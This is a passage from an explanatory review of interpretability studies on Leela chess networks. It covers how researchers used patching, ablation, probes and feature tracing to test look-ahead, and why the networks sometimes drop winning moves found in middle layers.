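Jenner and colleagues also looked for the opposite flow, in which the network computes what a piece will do after it reaches its future square. By inspecting attention patterns, they identified 22 heads that mostly connect squares a knight's move apart, 27 that do the same for bishops and 29 for rooks. In the example, no rook is on h4 yet in the starting position, but a rook head could carry information from h4 to the squares a rook there would attack, including those on the way to the king.

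To test this, they cut every link leading out of the third move's target square, in the heads for the piece that makes the move, except the link to the piece's starting square. In the example, the starting square is d4, so the network could still connect the rook with h4, and only the consequences of the rook being there should become harder to compute. The example is only an illustration, because the experiment used puzzles that continue beyond the third move and so have further consequences to analyse.

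The log-odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Cutting the links out of the same square in the heads for other pieces had little effect, as did cutting the links out of a random square. The control with other pieces is more informative, because a random square may be irrelevant to the tactic, while the other heads lose their links out of the same future square. The effect therefore depends on the combination of the future square and the piece that will go there.

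These heads probably also have simpler functions, such as tracking which pieces currently attack each other. Jenner and colleagues don't present them as a complete mechanism for looking ahead.

### Reading the third move with a probe

Patching and ablation show that the third move's target square holds important information, but not what that information is. To read it directly, Jenner and colleagues trained probes on the vectors after each layer. A probe is a small model trained to predict one fact from the network's internal state.

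They modelled the probe on the link in L12H12. Let *t*₁ be the target of the first move, which is available from the network's output, and let **h**(*y*) be the vector for a square *y*. The probe gives each of the 64 squares a score:

score(*y*) = (*U* **h**(*y*)) · (*V* **h**(*t*₁)) + *c*

Here *U* and *V* are learned matrices that each reduce a vector from 768 numbers to 32, and *c* is a learned constant. The probe converts the scores into probabilities and predicts the square with the highest probability. Researchers call this probe bilinear because it multiplies two vectors from the network together. *U* and *V* contain about 49,000 numbers in total, so the probe itself has little capacity to analyse a chess position.

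In the example, the probe receives g6 and must predict h4. A second probe with its own matrices then receives h4 and must predict d4, where the rook starts. The two predictions together give the whole move.

Jenner and colleagues trained the probes on 70% of the puzzles and tested them on the rest. After layer 12, the first probe found the correct target square in 92% of the test puzzles. This figure covers only the target square, although the paper's abstract describes it as predicting the move. Accuracy mostly rose from layer to layer up to layer 12, as expected if the network gradually works out the continuation.

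They then trained the same kind of probe on a copy of T82 with random parameters, and it reached only 15% accuracy. Guessing among 64 squares would give less than 2%, so even an untrained network retains enough information about the board for a probe to beat chance. The other 77 percentage points depend on what T82 learned in training.

However, an untrained network is a fairly weak baseline. A trained network probably represents many useful facts about the current position, such as which squares are under attack and how exposed the king is. A probe might infer a likely third move from these facts even if the network never did so.

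### From readable information to information in use

In *38.3 - Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* (2024), the podcast host Daniel Filan asked Jenner how strong the evidence from the probe was. Jenner called the result very suggestive, but said that on its own it would have left him worried about any claim about the network's mechanism. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) makes the same point more generally, noting that a probe can find information that the network encodes but doesn't necessarily use to choose its move. For instance, T82 could encode that a rook on h4 would be strong and still choose the knight move because of an unrelated heuristic about sacrifices near the king.

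In that case, disturbing h4 should leave the knight move's probability almost unchanged. The patching and ablation experiments rule this out for many of the puzzles, because interfering with the network changes its choice of move. These experiments don't use the probe, so its weaknesses don't affect them.

Interventions can show that the network needs the information stored on h4, but reading that information as "the rook comes here next" is an interpretation. The probe supplies evidence about what the information represents. Both kinds of evidence appear at the same squares and at about the same layers.

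Direct evidence that the network uses what the probe finds would be more convincing. Jenner told Filan that subtracting the probe's direction from the network's internal state often damaged its play, but that other, random changes did similar damage. The result is therefore inconclusive. The researchers also had no experiment in which adding information from the probe made the network switch to a particular different move. Such an experiment would show that the network reads the representation the same way the probe does.

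Jenner and colleagues also measured how patching and ablation affected the network's value output, its estimated chance of winning, instead of the move's probability. The move score comes directly from the vectors of two squares, while the value combines information from all 64. The results were similar. Interfering with the third move therefore lowered the estimated chance of winning, as it should if the rook's mate is part of why the position is winning. The two outputs share the same 15 layers, so this check isn't fully independent.

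### What the choice of solved puzzles does to the results

Jenner and colleagues kept only the puzzles that T82 solves so that they could use the published solutions to identify which squares to test. If the network chooses a wrong move, it may be representing any of many wrong continuations, and a researcher wouldn't know which one to look for.

The figures therefore cover only puzzles that the network solves. Across all difficult positions, a probe might decode the right third move much less than 92% of the time. The study also can't show whether T82's mistakes come from looking ahead along a wrong line or from not looking ahead at all. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* later repeats these tests on puzzles where the network's final answer is wrong.

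The selection of puzzles can't easily explain the main results, though, because they compare squares, or attention weights, within the same solved puzzles. A network that found the knight sacrifice from the pattern around g6 alone would also pass the filter, but patching h4 would then do no special harm. The choice of corrupted positions is more of a concern. Changes that make the first move fail for an obvious reason tend to drop out, so the remaining ones often spoil a later move, as the change on h6 does. This helps expose a look-ahead mechanism if there is one, but it probably makes the average effects larger than arbitrary changes would.

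Some puzzles show no effect even after all this filtering. Jenner told Filan that the effects tend to be large where they occur, often lowering a probability of 50% or 60% to about 10%. The researchers looked at some of the exceptions by hand and thought they could explain them, though Jenner conceded that their explanations might not persuade readers. He guessed that the network always does some look-ahead, but that heuristics are sometimes enough to find the move without it.

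### Could a long pattern produce the same results?

A commenter on the LessWrong post argued that none of the experiments can distinguish look-ahead from what he called multi-move pattern recognition. A network could learn from many examples that a knight sacrifice on g6 tends to be good when the king is on h8, the queen or a bishop covers g8, and a rook is ready to reach the h-file. It could later learn that the sacrifice fails if a black knight on g2 guards h4, or if a black bishop on d2 can go back to h6 and block the check. A network that checked these conditions would also need information about h4, so erasing the contents of that square would hurt it too.

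The commenter used "look-ahead" only for a general procedure that predicts moves and then assesses the positions they lead to. Such a procedure would find the bishop's defence even if no training game contained it, whereas a learned pattern would miss it. He proposed a test in which a network learns both to choose moves and to predict forced mates, with one tactical theme left out of the training data for mates. A network that looks ahead should still predict mates with that theme, since it can find the moves and recognise the final position.

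Jenner replied that he saw a continuous range between the two. A network might have learned a pattern that applies only to these squares, or also to their mirror image, or to any rook mate that a bishop can block, and so on up to a fully general algorithm. He placed Leela somewhere in the middle. He thought the attention-head results were evidence against Leela using a collection of narrow patterns, because the same components handle future moves in a broad range of positions.

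That reply is partly convincing. L12H12 links different pairs of squares in each puzzle, depending on the moves, and the piece heads work in the same way. If the network had memorised thousands of tactics separately, there would be no obvious reason for them to share this mechanism. But the experiments used puzzles from ordinary human games and didn't test themes that were missing from the network's training, so they don't show how far the mechanism generalises. The results are good evidence of look-ahead in the broader sense, which doesn't require a general procedure. They are much weaker evidence that the network plays through the line step by step, since nobody has found a representation of the board after the pawn takes the knight.

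### The limits that the researchers set

Jenner and colleagues say they don't have a precise description of the algorithm. They found some of the places where the network stores information and some of the heads that move it, but they didn't determine how T82 selects h4 as the rook's destination or evaluates the result as good. Jenner told Filan that the network might work backward from the mate to a move that prepares it, or forward from each candidate move to the best follow-up. The experiments don't distinguish between these.

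The study also follows only one line of play in each puzzle, so it doesn't test whether the network compares several lines, which Jenner and colleagues would regard as search. A network could instead examine one promising continuation and, if it fails, fall back on a move that looks safe. Jenner tried a few positions with two different ways to start a mating attack. The network's evaluation stayed high when he interfered with either one alone, but interfering with both lowered it by more than the two separate effects combined. He suspects that Leela sometimes compares lines, but this trial was brief and unpublished. *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* later examines longer and alternative lines.

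Jenner and colleagues called their findings "an existence proof of learned look-ahead" in the preprint and "clear evidence" in the conference version. In both versions, they claim only that the network looks ahead in certain positions. Jenner wrote in the comments on his LessWrong post that the mechanisms seem to be much rarer in random positions than in the selected puzzles, although this was an informal observation. He added that much of Leela's strength comes from making very good decisions in ordinary positions and accumulating advantages over a game.

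## How many moves ahead and how many lines the network follows, 2025 to 2026

Jenner and colleagues followed one line of play in each puzzle, as far as the network's next turn. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Diogo Cruz applied the same patching, probing and ablation tests to later moves, and to positions where the network's output is split between two moves. He used the same version of T82, so his results extend the earlier ones directly.

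Cruz concludes that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead. As in the 2024 study, this count includes both players' moves, so the seventh move is the network's fourth. Chess players call checkmate on that move a mate in four.

### Sorting puzzles by where the pieces land

The 2024 effects were stronger when the opponent's reply captured the piece that had just moved. Cruz therefore sorted puzzles by the squares their moves land on, numbering each new square in order from 1. The knight sacrifice on g6 is a 112 puzzle, because the knight and the capturing pawn both land on g6 and the rook lands on h4. If all three moves land on different squares, the puzzle is a 123.

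Cruz then patched the target squares in every group with at least 50 puzzles. How much a future square matters depends on the two moves before it:

| Pattern of three consecutive moves | What happens | Effect of patching the last square |
|---|---|---|
| AAC | The opponent captures the piece that just moved, and the network then moves elsewhere | Strong |
| ABC | All three moves go to different squares | Moderate |
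| ACC | The network captures the piece that the opponent just moved | Weak |

The order is the same whether the last of the three moves is the puzzle's third or fifth. For the seventh move, AAC and ABC have about the same effect, and ACC still has a smaller one. Recaptures are often easy to find, which might explain why they matter least, but Cruz did not test this.

### From the fifth move to the seventh

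Patching the fifth move's target square has a noticeable effect in most groups. The effect is largest in 11223 puzzles, where the network gives up a piece on one square and another on a second, then attacks on a third. In 11233 puzzles, which end with a recapture, the effect is close to zero.

The evidence that the network looks ahead to the seventh move is weak. Cruz had about 2,200 seven-move puzzles, and patching the seventh move's square had a small effect in most groups. In the 1123456 group, a probe for that square did only slightly better on T82 than on a network with random parameters. Cruz describes the seventh move as near the limit of the network's look-ahead. The results may understate T82's ability, because the puzzle selection required it to find the first three moves but not the fifth or the seventh. In some puzzles, it may have been following a different continuation.

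Probes also decoded the opponent's moves with high accuracy, although the fourth move was harder to decode than the fifth. Patching the opponent's squares had no significant direct effect in any group where those squares differed from the network's own. T82 evidently encodes the likely replies, but these tests don't show that it relies on them. Cruz suggests that it uses them less directly.

L12H12, the attention head that links the third move's target to the first's, also works over longer distances. In 11223 and 11234 puzzles it carries information from the fifth move's square to the first's, and in a few seven-move groups it carries a little from the seventh. Cruz takes this as a sign that the network learned a general mechanism for certain patterns of moves rather than a separate rule for each distance. This supports Jenner's view that Leela doesn't rely on a collection of narrow patterns.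 But in 12334 puzzles the head links different squares from those Cruz's hypothesis predicts, and in 12344 puzzles its function is unclear.

L12H12 is also more specialised than the 2024 averages suggested. It matters most in 112 puzzles that end in checkmate. In some longer puzzles without a mate, another head in the same layer, L12H17, matters more. In 122 and 123 puzzles, patching any single head makes little difference. If T82 looks ahead in those positions, it must spread the work over many components or use a mechanism these tests don't detect. Cruz says his results can't settle whether the network plans or matches sophisticated patterns.

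### Two lines in one position

To find out whether T82 follows more than one line, Cruz searched about four million Lichess puzzles for positions with two clear candidates and found 609. In each, the network had to give each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. After either move, it had to give at least 70% to one reply, and then at least 70% to one follow-up. One of the lines had to be the published solution, and that solution could not end in mate. The first and third moves of the two lines had to go to four different squares.

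In these puzzles, the network rates the solution and a clearly worse move about equally. The 2024 tests left out such positions, but Cruz could include them because he used the network's own choices to define the second line.

Patching the first target square of one line consistently raised the odds of the other line's first move. Patching the third move's square often had the same effect, which suggests that each candidate move's score depends partly on its own continuation. The effects were smaller than in puzzles with one line, and the averages come from groups of only 36 to 111 puzzles.

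This is reasonable evidence that T82 represents two lines in a single forward pass, but it doesn't show that T82 compares them and picks the better one. The move probabilities must add up to 100%, so lowering one leading move's raw score raises the other's probability. Suppose two moves have 45% each and all the others share 10%. If patching lowers the second move's raw score by 1, its weight falls by a factor of 2.72, and the first move rises to 63% even though nothing in its own line has changed.

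A network that compares lines in a stronger sense would work out where each one leads and use the difference to decide. Cruz's experiment doesn't test for that. A better test would spoil one line and check whether the other move's raw score, before conversion to probabilities, changes.

L12H12 shows little sign of such an exchange. In the two-line puzzles, it linked the square of the third move to that of the first within each line, but made no significant links between the lines. Cruz did find links between lines in positions he composed, where two different first moves both lead to mate in two. In one of these positions, T82 played neither mate, although L12H12 still weakly linked the right squares. A network can therefore represent a winning line without playing it, and *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* examines this gap in puzzles that the network gets wrong.

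### Breaking BT4 into features

Cruz patched one square or one attention head at a time. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to trace the whole computation in BT4's policy network, from the board to the move.

Single neurons are hard to interpret because a network uses the same numbers to represent many unrelated features, which researchers call superposition. Lin and colleagues trained a simpler substitute for each part of each layer. Each substitute reproduces the original part's output from a few active features.

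For the feed-forward part, which transforms each square's vector separately, they used a transcoder. If **x** is the vector for a square:

**z** = TopK(*E* **x** + **b**), and output ≈ *D* **z** + **d**

The matrix *E* scores 16,384 possible features. TopK keeps the 30 highest scores and sets the rest to zero. *D* then multiplies each remaining feature's fixed vector by its score and adds the results. *E*, *D*, **b** and **d** are learned.

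For the attention part they used low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa. It replaces the 32 heads of a layer with 16,384 much simpler ones, each of which carries a single number between squares:

*z*(*i*) = Σ *A*(*i*, *j*) · *v*(*j*), summed over all squares *j*

Here *v*(*j*) is the number the feature reads from square *j*, and *A*(*i*, *j*) is the weight with which square *i* receives it. Again, only 30 features stay active on each square. The sum has one term per square, so it shows where a signal came from. For example, a feature on h7 may get most of its activity from a bishop on d3.

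Each of BT4's 15 layers has two such parts, so the full set has 491,520 features. Up to 57,600 feature-square pairs are active in any one position.

The substitutes recover much of the computation, but not all of it. In every layer, they explain more than 60% of the variance in the original output, and their average error is less than 30% of the output's size. The fit is worst for attention in the middle layers. These figures describe one part of the network at a time. Lin and colleagues don't report how BT4 would play with every substitute in place, when small errors could build up. Their interventions avoid this problem because they are made in the original network.

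Three chess players, rated above 2100, 2000 and 1000, scored the features from 1 to 5. Transcoder features averaged 4.15 for consistency, or how reliably a feature responds to the same thing, compared with 3.73 for Lorsa features and 2.05 for the network's original neurons. Complexity scores were lower, at 2.25, 2.54 and 1.45 respectively, so many of the readable features represent fairly simple things.

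Lin and colleagues also wrote explicit rules for selected features and checked them against the board. A feature for enemy knights fit its rule perfectly. Another, which they interpret as a mate threat by the enemy queen, fit its rule in 67% of its activations but was active on only 10% of the squares where the rule applied. They think the 10% figure is low because their descriptions are broader than the features. They could not interpret some other features. Monroe and colleagues found similar tactical features in Maia-3 with another kind of transcoder, and many of the features for forks and pins were most active on the squares involved.

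### A graph for each candidate move

To find out which features matter for a move, Lin and colleagues use steering, which adds or subtracts a feature's vector during a forward pass:

**h**′ = **h** + α *a* **w**

**h** is the internal state on a square, *a* is how active the feature is, **w** is the feature's vector, and α sets the strength. Setting α = −1 removes the feature's contribution.

To build the graph, they first remove each active feature separately and record how the move's probability changes. They keep the features with the largest effects, 200 in their detailed example and 100 for the statistics. Then, for each pair of these features, they remove the one from the earlier layer and draw a link if the later one's activity changes by more than 10% of its original value. They call the resulting graph a reasoning pathway. The graph maps causes inside the network, and describing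 them as reasoning is an interpretation.

Three measures compare the pathways of the two most probable moves. Path overlap is the share of features that the two have in common:

overlap = (features in both pathways) / (features in either pathway)

Path cohesion is the average effect of earlier features on later ones within a pathway. Path coupling is the average effect of earlier features in one pathway on later features in the other.

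The table gives the overlaps. The last column converts them into shared features, assuming 100 features per pathway.

| Positions | Path overlap | Shared features, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7.05% | 13 |
| Confident (top move leads by at least 80 percentage points) | 1.63% | 3 |
| Confused (top move leads by at most 20 points) | 8.39% | 15 |
| Both moves start from the same square | 13.7% | 24 |
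| Randomly chosen features | 0.17% | fewer than 1 |

In confident positions, cohesion was 67.1% and coupling 1.8%, so removing a feature strongly affected later features in the same pathway and barely affected those in the other. Cohesion was also higher than coupling in the other groups. Lin and colleagues conclude that BT4 works on candidate moves in parallel, using largely separate features for each within one forward pass.

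The contrast is probably real, but smaller than it appears in the confident positions. If the top move leads by 80 percentage points, the second can have a probability of at most 10%. Effects on such an unlikely move are small, so noise may determine which features are listed. For this reason, Lin and colleagues mostly restrict their detailed analysis to moves above 25%. A network would also have the least need to compare moves in confident positions. In confused positions, the pathways share about five times as many features. Some of these could be part of a comparison, but they could equally represent facts about the board that matter to both moves.

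### How the policy output keeps moves apart

The policy output that Monroe and Chalmers describe makes this kind of parallel computation easy. Each move's score depends only on the final vectors of its starting and landing squares, so two moves with no squares in common depend on four different vectors. The network can collect the information for both moves at the same time, without a step that selects one to work on first. Moves of the same piece share a starting square, which is consistent with their higher overlap.

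In 1,000 random positions, Lin and colleagues measured how much of the effect on the top move came from features on that move's two squares. The share rose through the network and approached 100% by the last layer. The design makes that final figure almost inevitable, because by then the other 62 squares can no longer affect the move's score.

Some of the low overlap may have the same cause. In Lin and colleagues' notation, the same feature on two squares counts as two instances. If the overlap figures use the same convention, moves to different squares will almost automatically have different features in the last layers. The design does not require separate features in the early and middle layers, so overlap figures for each layer would be a better test of what BT4 learned.

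### A missed checkmate

In the main example, White can checkmate by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen (Qxh7). The bishop on d3 protects the queen there, and no black piece can capture it. BT4 almost never misses a mate in one, but here it gives Qxh7 only 28.8%. Its first choice, at 35.8%, is the pawn move fxg7+, which captures the knight on g7 with check. A queen capture on d7 gets 26.1%.

Part of the pathway for the mate makes sense in chess terms. Three Lorsa features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, carry information about the bishop from its square, d3, to h7. Cutting these links lowered the probability of Qxh7 from 28.75% to 23.35%. Subtracting the features at double strength lowered it to 0.7%. Lin and colleagues used double strength because several layers hold near-copies of the same signal, but this setting does more than remove the features.

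Another feature marks squares that an enemy rook covers along its rank. The black rook on f7 covers the knight on g7, but the knight blocks it from reaching h7, so the feature is active only on g7. When Lin and colleagues copied the feature's activity to h7, as if the rook also defended the pawn there, the probability of Qxh7 fell to 9.32%, and several later features for queen attacks on h7 became inactive. The network evidently used the fact that the rook does not guard h7.

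The hesitation comes from an unexpected place, White's own pawn on g2:

| Change | Qxh7 (mate) | fxg7+ | Qxd7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 35.8% | 26.1% |
| Pawn on g2 removed from the board | 91.7% | 0.26% | 0.61% |
| Only the feature for the pawn on g2 removed | 90.6% | 1.20% | 0.28% |

The pawn has nothing to do with the mate, but it protects the white queen on h3. Lin and colleagues argue that the network gives too much weight to this protection, treats White's position as secure, and so favours a cautious move. Removing the pawn feature made a queen-exchange feature on h3 37% less active, and that feature tends to be more active when the queen is protected.

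The table is strong evidence that the pawn feature causes the hesitation, but the explanation of why it does so is much less certain. Subtracting the queen-exchange feature at double strength raised Qxh7 by only 3.62 percentage points, compared with 61.8 for removing the pawn feature. It also raised Qxd7 by 2.03 points, while removing the pawn feature almost eliminated that move. A second proposed link, in which a threat of checks by an enemy rook or queen shifts from g2 to g7, lowered fxg7+ by 3.2 points out of a total drop of 34.6. Most of the pawn feature's effect must come through features that the explanation doesn't include.

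### Where the two studies agree

Cruz studied a different Leela network from Lin and colleagues and used different methods, but both found that information about a later move is carried to the square of an earlier one. One of the additional examples in the BT4 study has the same moves as the puzzle from 2024, a knight sacrifice on g6 followed by a rook mate on h4. Features for the rook's attack are active on h4, and a Lorsa feature in the last layer helps carry this information to g6. In T82, the attention head L12H12 moves information in a similar way. Both studies also found that the networks mostly keep information about different candidate moves separate.

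The two studies measure different things. Cruz tested lines of play, with a first move, a reply and a follow-up. A pathway in BT4 can consist entirely of facts about the current board, such as which squares a bishop controls, so parallel pathways are not necessarily parallel lines of play. Lin and colleagues did not measure how far ahead BT4 looks, and the limit near the seventh move applies only to T82.

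The evidence on the opponent's replies is harder to reconcile. Cruz found no direct effect from patching the squares of those replies, while Lin and colleagues describe a BT4 pathway that takes a plausible reply into account. In the position they examine, only knight to e5 keeps White's advantage, and BT4 gives that move 42.7%. The pathway includes features that they connect with a later queen check on f7 and with Black's reply of queen to e7. But this is one selected position, and the account depends on how they interpret the features. The two networks may differ, or BT4's features may describe where the black queen can go now without predicting that it will go there.

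Both networks also have the same kind of policy output, so the separation between candidate moves could come from Leela's design. DeepMind's main networks instead separate candidates by running a forward pass for each move.

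## Correct moves found in middle layers and dropped at the output, 2025 to 2026

T82, the Leela network in which Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead, sometimes fails to play a winning move, as BT4 did when it missed the checkmate. In many of these cases, the winning move is the most probable one partway through the network but loses its lead in the last layers. In *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied whether a network improves its answer gradually from layer to layer. They later retitled the study *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* and revised it to focus on the dropped moves, which they attribute mainly to a learned preference for safe play.

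### Reading a move from an unfinished forward pass

T82 produces a move only after its last layer, but researchers can calculate which move it would play if all the layers after a chosen one added nothing. This is the idea behind the logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced for language models in 2020.

Each part of a transformer layer adds its output to a running total, kept as a vector for each token. In many transformers, the layers normalise only the copy of the vector they read, so the running total keeps the same form throughout. A researcher can take the total after any layer, apply the network's final normalisation and feed the result to the output head.

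T82 instead normalises the running total itself, twice in every layer:

**h**′ = Norm(2.34 **h** + attention(**h**))

next **h** = Norm(2.34 **h**′ + feed-forward(**h**′))

Here **h** holds the vectors of the squares. For each vector, Norm subtracts the mean of its numbers, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each number by a learned scale and adds a learned bias. T82's layers are numbered from 0 to 14, so a vector taken after layer 8 hasn't gone through the last twelve normalizations and isn't in the form that the output head normally receives.

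Sandmann and colleagues solved this by sending the vector through the remaining layers with the outputs of their attention and feed-forward parts set to zero. They kept the learned scales and recalculated the means and standard deviations, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor of 2.34. They also removed the later layers' learned biases, because these are contributions from those layers too. Keeping them would have changed puzzle accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer.

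The adapted logit lens has no trained parameters of its own. Some other versions train a small translator for each layer to match the network's final output. That training would have penalised the disagreements between middle layers and output that the study was about.

### Strength by layer

Each layer's reading gives a probability for every legal move, so it can play chess by choosing the most probable one. Sandmann and colleagues ran a tournament in which every pair of readings played 400 games this way from 200 openings. To set the rating scale, they included the Leela policy network from DeepMind's comparison and fixed its rating at 2292. They also ran the readings as Lichess bots, which played only against other bots.

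| Reading taken after | Tournament Elo | Lichess blitz |
|---|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 | 545 |
| Layer 0 | 609 | 631 |
| Layer 5 | 993 | 815 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 | 860 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 | 946 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 | 1205 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 | 1482 |
| Layer 14, the output | 2268 | 2099 |

The ratings climb quickly up to layer 5, gain only 89 points over the next five layers, and then gain 1,186 points between layer 10 and the output. The last layer adds 598 of those points, so by the Elo formula the full network should score about 97% against moves read from layer 13.

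The lens detects only information that the policy output can already use, so a middle layer can get a low rating even when the network has computed a lot by that point. Jenner and colleagues found that by layer 10 the square of a future rook move already held information that the network needed, yet a player that chooses moves from the lens reading at that layer is weak.

The move rankings don't converge steadily on the final ranking. They bear little relation to it until about layer 12, although the probabilities are spread out by about the same amount at every stage. In one puzzle, Black wins by sacrificing a knight on g3 with check. White's h-pawn takes the knight, and a rook mates on h6. The rankings favour queen moves before the first layer and captures in layers 0 to 4. The knight check leads with 27% after layer 6, but a losing queen check leads with 49% after layer 9. The knight check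 leads again with 39% after layer 11, a rook move leads with 52% after layer 12, and the knight check finishes with 88%.

### Forgotten puzzles

In that example, the right move returns by the final output. A forgotten puzzle is one that some intermediate layer solves but the final output gets wrong. "Forgotten" is a metaphor, because T82 chooses a move only once, at the output, rather than choosing one after layer 6 and rejecting it later.

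T82 solved 88.6% of the 10,000 puzzles from DeepMind's study. Sandmann and colleagues' results imply that on about 450 puzzles, roughly 40% of those it failed, T82 found the correct move in a middle layer but dropped it at the output. The same gap between the best intermediate result and the output appeared in four other Leela networks with different sizes and training.

For a larger sample, they searched the Lichess database with filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, which favour puzzles that a weak network can't solve. They also required T82 to assign a probability above 50% to each of the solver's later moves after the earlier moves had been played. They found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that T82 solved under the same filters.

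In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice, meaning that the solver's material balance falls below its starting level at some point. This figure is high partly because of the filters, since weak networks tend to miss sacrifices. Among the unfiltered puzzles, which give a fairer comparison, 57% of the forgotten ones involve a sacrifice, against 26% of the solved ones.

T82 plays a quiet move, neither a capture nor a check, in 68.3% of the forgotten puzzles. Even a random wrong move would usually be quiet, because nearly all the solutions begin with a forcing move and most legal moves in a typical position are quiet. The figure is therefore weaker evidence of caution than it seems.

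The solution ends in checkmate in 45.6% of the forgotten puzzles, and about half of these are mates in two. In one of them, Black can capture on f1 with the queen, giving check, and mate on the next move:

| Reading taken after | Queen takes f1 (wins) | Queen to c8 | Queen to d7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Layer 0 | 45.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Layer 5 | 66.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Layer 11 | 60.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
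| Layer 12 | 88.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Layer 13 | 30.6% | 2.4% | 7.4% |
| Output | 5.8% | 37.0% | 24.7% |

T82 plays the queen to c8, after which Stockfish evaluates Black as almost five pawns behind. Most of the correct move's fall happens in layer 13 here, but the last layer is more often responsible. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the solution is still present after the last layer's attention part and then disappears in its feed-forward part.

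Other cases are much less dramatic. In another mate in two, the final probabilities are 35.99% for the winning queen sacrifice and 36.12% for a pawn move. In a third puzzle, a winning rook sacrifice falls from 88% after layer 10 to 12% at the output, but the rook check that replaces it leads to a roughly equal position according to Stockfish. The count of 8,648 therefore includes near ties and reasonable alternatives as well as disastrous mistakes.

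### What the value output recognises

T82's value output seems inconsistent with its policy. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, it gives a higher winning chance after the right move than after the move T82 chose. In the queen sacrifice example, it puts Black's winning chance at 99.8% after the capture on f1 and 0.3% after the retreat to c8.

However, Sandmann and colleagues got these estimates by making each move on the board and running the network again. The 97.0% therefore doesn't show that T82 identified the right move during the forward pass in which it chose the wrong one. Before the move, the value output usually misses the win as well. Across the forgotten puzzles, its average estimate of the chance of winning is 21.6% in the starting position and 75.6% after the right move.

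The two outputs turn out to be consistent. If the policy gives move *m* the probability *P*(*m*), and *W*(*m*) is the winning chance that the value output assigns after that move, the starting position should have a winning chance of about:

*W* = Σ *P*(*m*) *W*(*m*)

This sum averages 23.0% over the forgotten puzzles, close to the direct estimate of 21.6%. The right move has an average probability of 16.9% and contributes 12.8 of the 23.0 percentage points. The value output therefore roughly predicts the results of a player who usually misses the winning move.

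This also helps explain why Leela networks solve more puzzles with the value rule than with the policy rule. With the value rule, the program plays the sacrifice before the network evaluates the position, which makes the win much easier to recognise.

### Look-ahead in puzzles the network gets wrong

The network might drop the correct move in the forgotten puzzles because its look-ahead fails. Sandmann and colleagues tested this by repeating Jenner and colleagues' patching, ablation and probing experiments on those puzzles. T82 gives the correct move some probability even when it plays a different move, so an intervention can still lower that probability.

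All three tests gave results similar to those on solved puzzles. Patching the squares of future moves had an outsized effect in the middle and late layers, though somewhat smaller than on solved puzzles. In 85.9% of the puzzles tested, patching the third move's square had a larger effect than 95% of patches to random squares. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

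The ablation cuts the same link in head L12H12 that Jenner and colleagues cut, from the third move's square to the first's. In the queen sacrifice example, this lowers the final probability of the winning capture from 5.8% to 1.0%, a drop of 1.79 in log-odds. In 61.6% of the forgotten puzzles, cutting this link does more damage than cutting the head's other 4,095 links together.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* identified extra heads. Two of them, L12H17 and L13H3, behaved much like L12H12, while two others in layer 11 had no visible effect.

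These results are good evidence that information about the winning continuation reaches the final layers, but they don't yet show that this information caused the right move to rank first in earlier layers. In the queen sacrifice, for example, the ablation explains much of the remaining 5.8% but may not explain the 88.3% after layer 12.

### Could a middle layer be right by chance?

Each puzzle yields 15 readings of the network's preferred move before the output, one at the input and one after each of layers 0 to 13. Some of these readings will be right for poor reasons. After layer 0, the capture on f1 already has 45.7% of the probability, but three other queen captures share almost all the rest. A player using the layer 0 readings would be rated about 600 Elo, and the choice here evidently reflects only a preference for captures. Since 77.9% of the solutions begin with a capture, that crude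 preference will often produce the right move.

A stricter test uses only the layer just before the output, where the right move ranked first in 3,781 of the 8,648 puzzles (43.7%). Sandmann and colleagues took 2,068 of these puzzles in which patching had also detected look-ahead, cut the links that carry the information, and checked whether the right move still ranked first after layer 13.

| Links cut | Right move loses the lead |
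|---|---|
| Third move's square to first, in L12H12 | 29.9% |
| All 4,095 other links in L12H12 | 9.8% |
| Strongest other link in L12H12 | 5.8% |
| Third move's square to first, in L12H12 and L13H3 | 44.4% |
| Strongest other link in each of the two heads | 7.5% |

The right move often had only a narrow lead, with a median probability of 39%, so almost any disturbance could remove it, which is why the controls matter. The look-ahead links still have a far larger effect than the controls. So in several hundred puzzles, the right move led partly because of look-ahead, but T82 played a different move.

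The true number could be higher, because information about the third move can also take other routes. But the test doesn't show that T82 worked out the solution in all 8,648 puzzles, although the paper's broader statements suggest it did. In many of them, the intermediate answer may have come from a heuristic for captures or checks that happened to give the correct move but was too unreliable to determine the final output.

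### A late shift toward safe play

Sandmann and colleagues then looked for whatever pushes the right move down. They measured how the moves favoured at each layer would change certain properties of the position, using the handcrafted evaluation terms of Stockfish 8. If *c* is such a term, *s* the position and *s*′ the position after move *m*, the preference of a layer is:

Δ*c* = Σ *P*(*m*) [*c*(*s*′) − *c*(*s*)]

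Suppose a layer gives 70% probability to a quiet move that improves the player's king safety by 10 centipawns, and 30% to an attacking move that worsens it by 20. The layer's preference for king safety is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20, or +1 centipawn.

They calculated this for 10,000 positions from games between engines, focusing on four terms: the safety of the player's own king, the vulnerability of the opponent's king, and each side's threats. Early and middle layers favour moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. From about layer 11, the network gives more weight to protecting its own king and reducing the opponent's threats, and less to attacking.

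The shift happens in the same layers as the large rise in playing strength. It could just reflect better chess, since weak players often attack when they should defend. Linking the shift to the forgotten puzzles requires an intervention experiment.

### Steering against caution

For each term and layer, Sandmann and colleagues calculated the direction in which a small change to the squares' vectors would most increase the network's final Δ*c*. Averaging over ordinary game positions and all squares gave a single direction **v** of length 1. During the forward pass, they then added it to every square:

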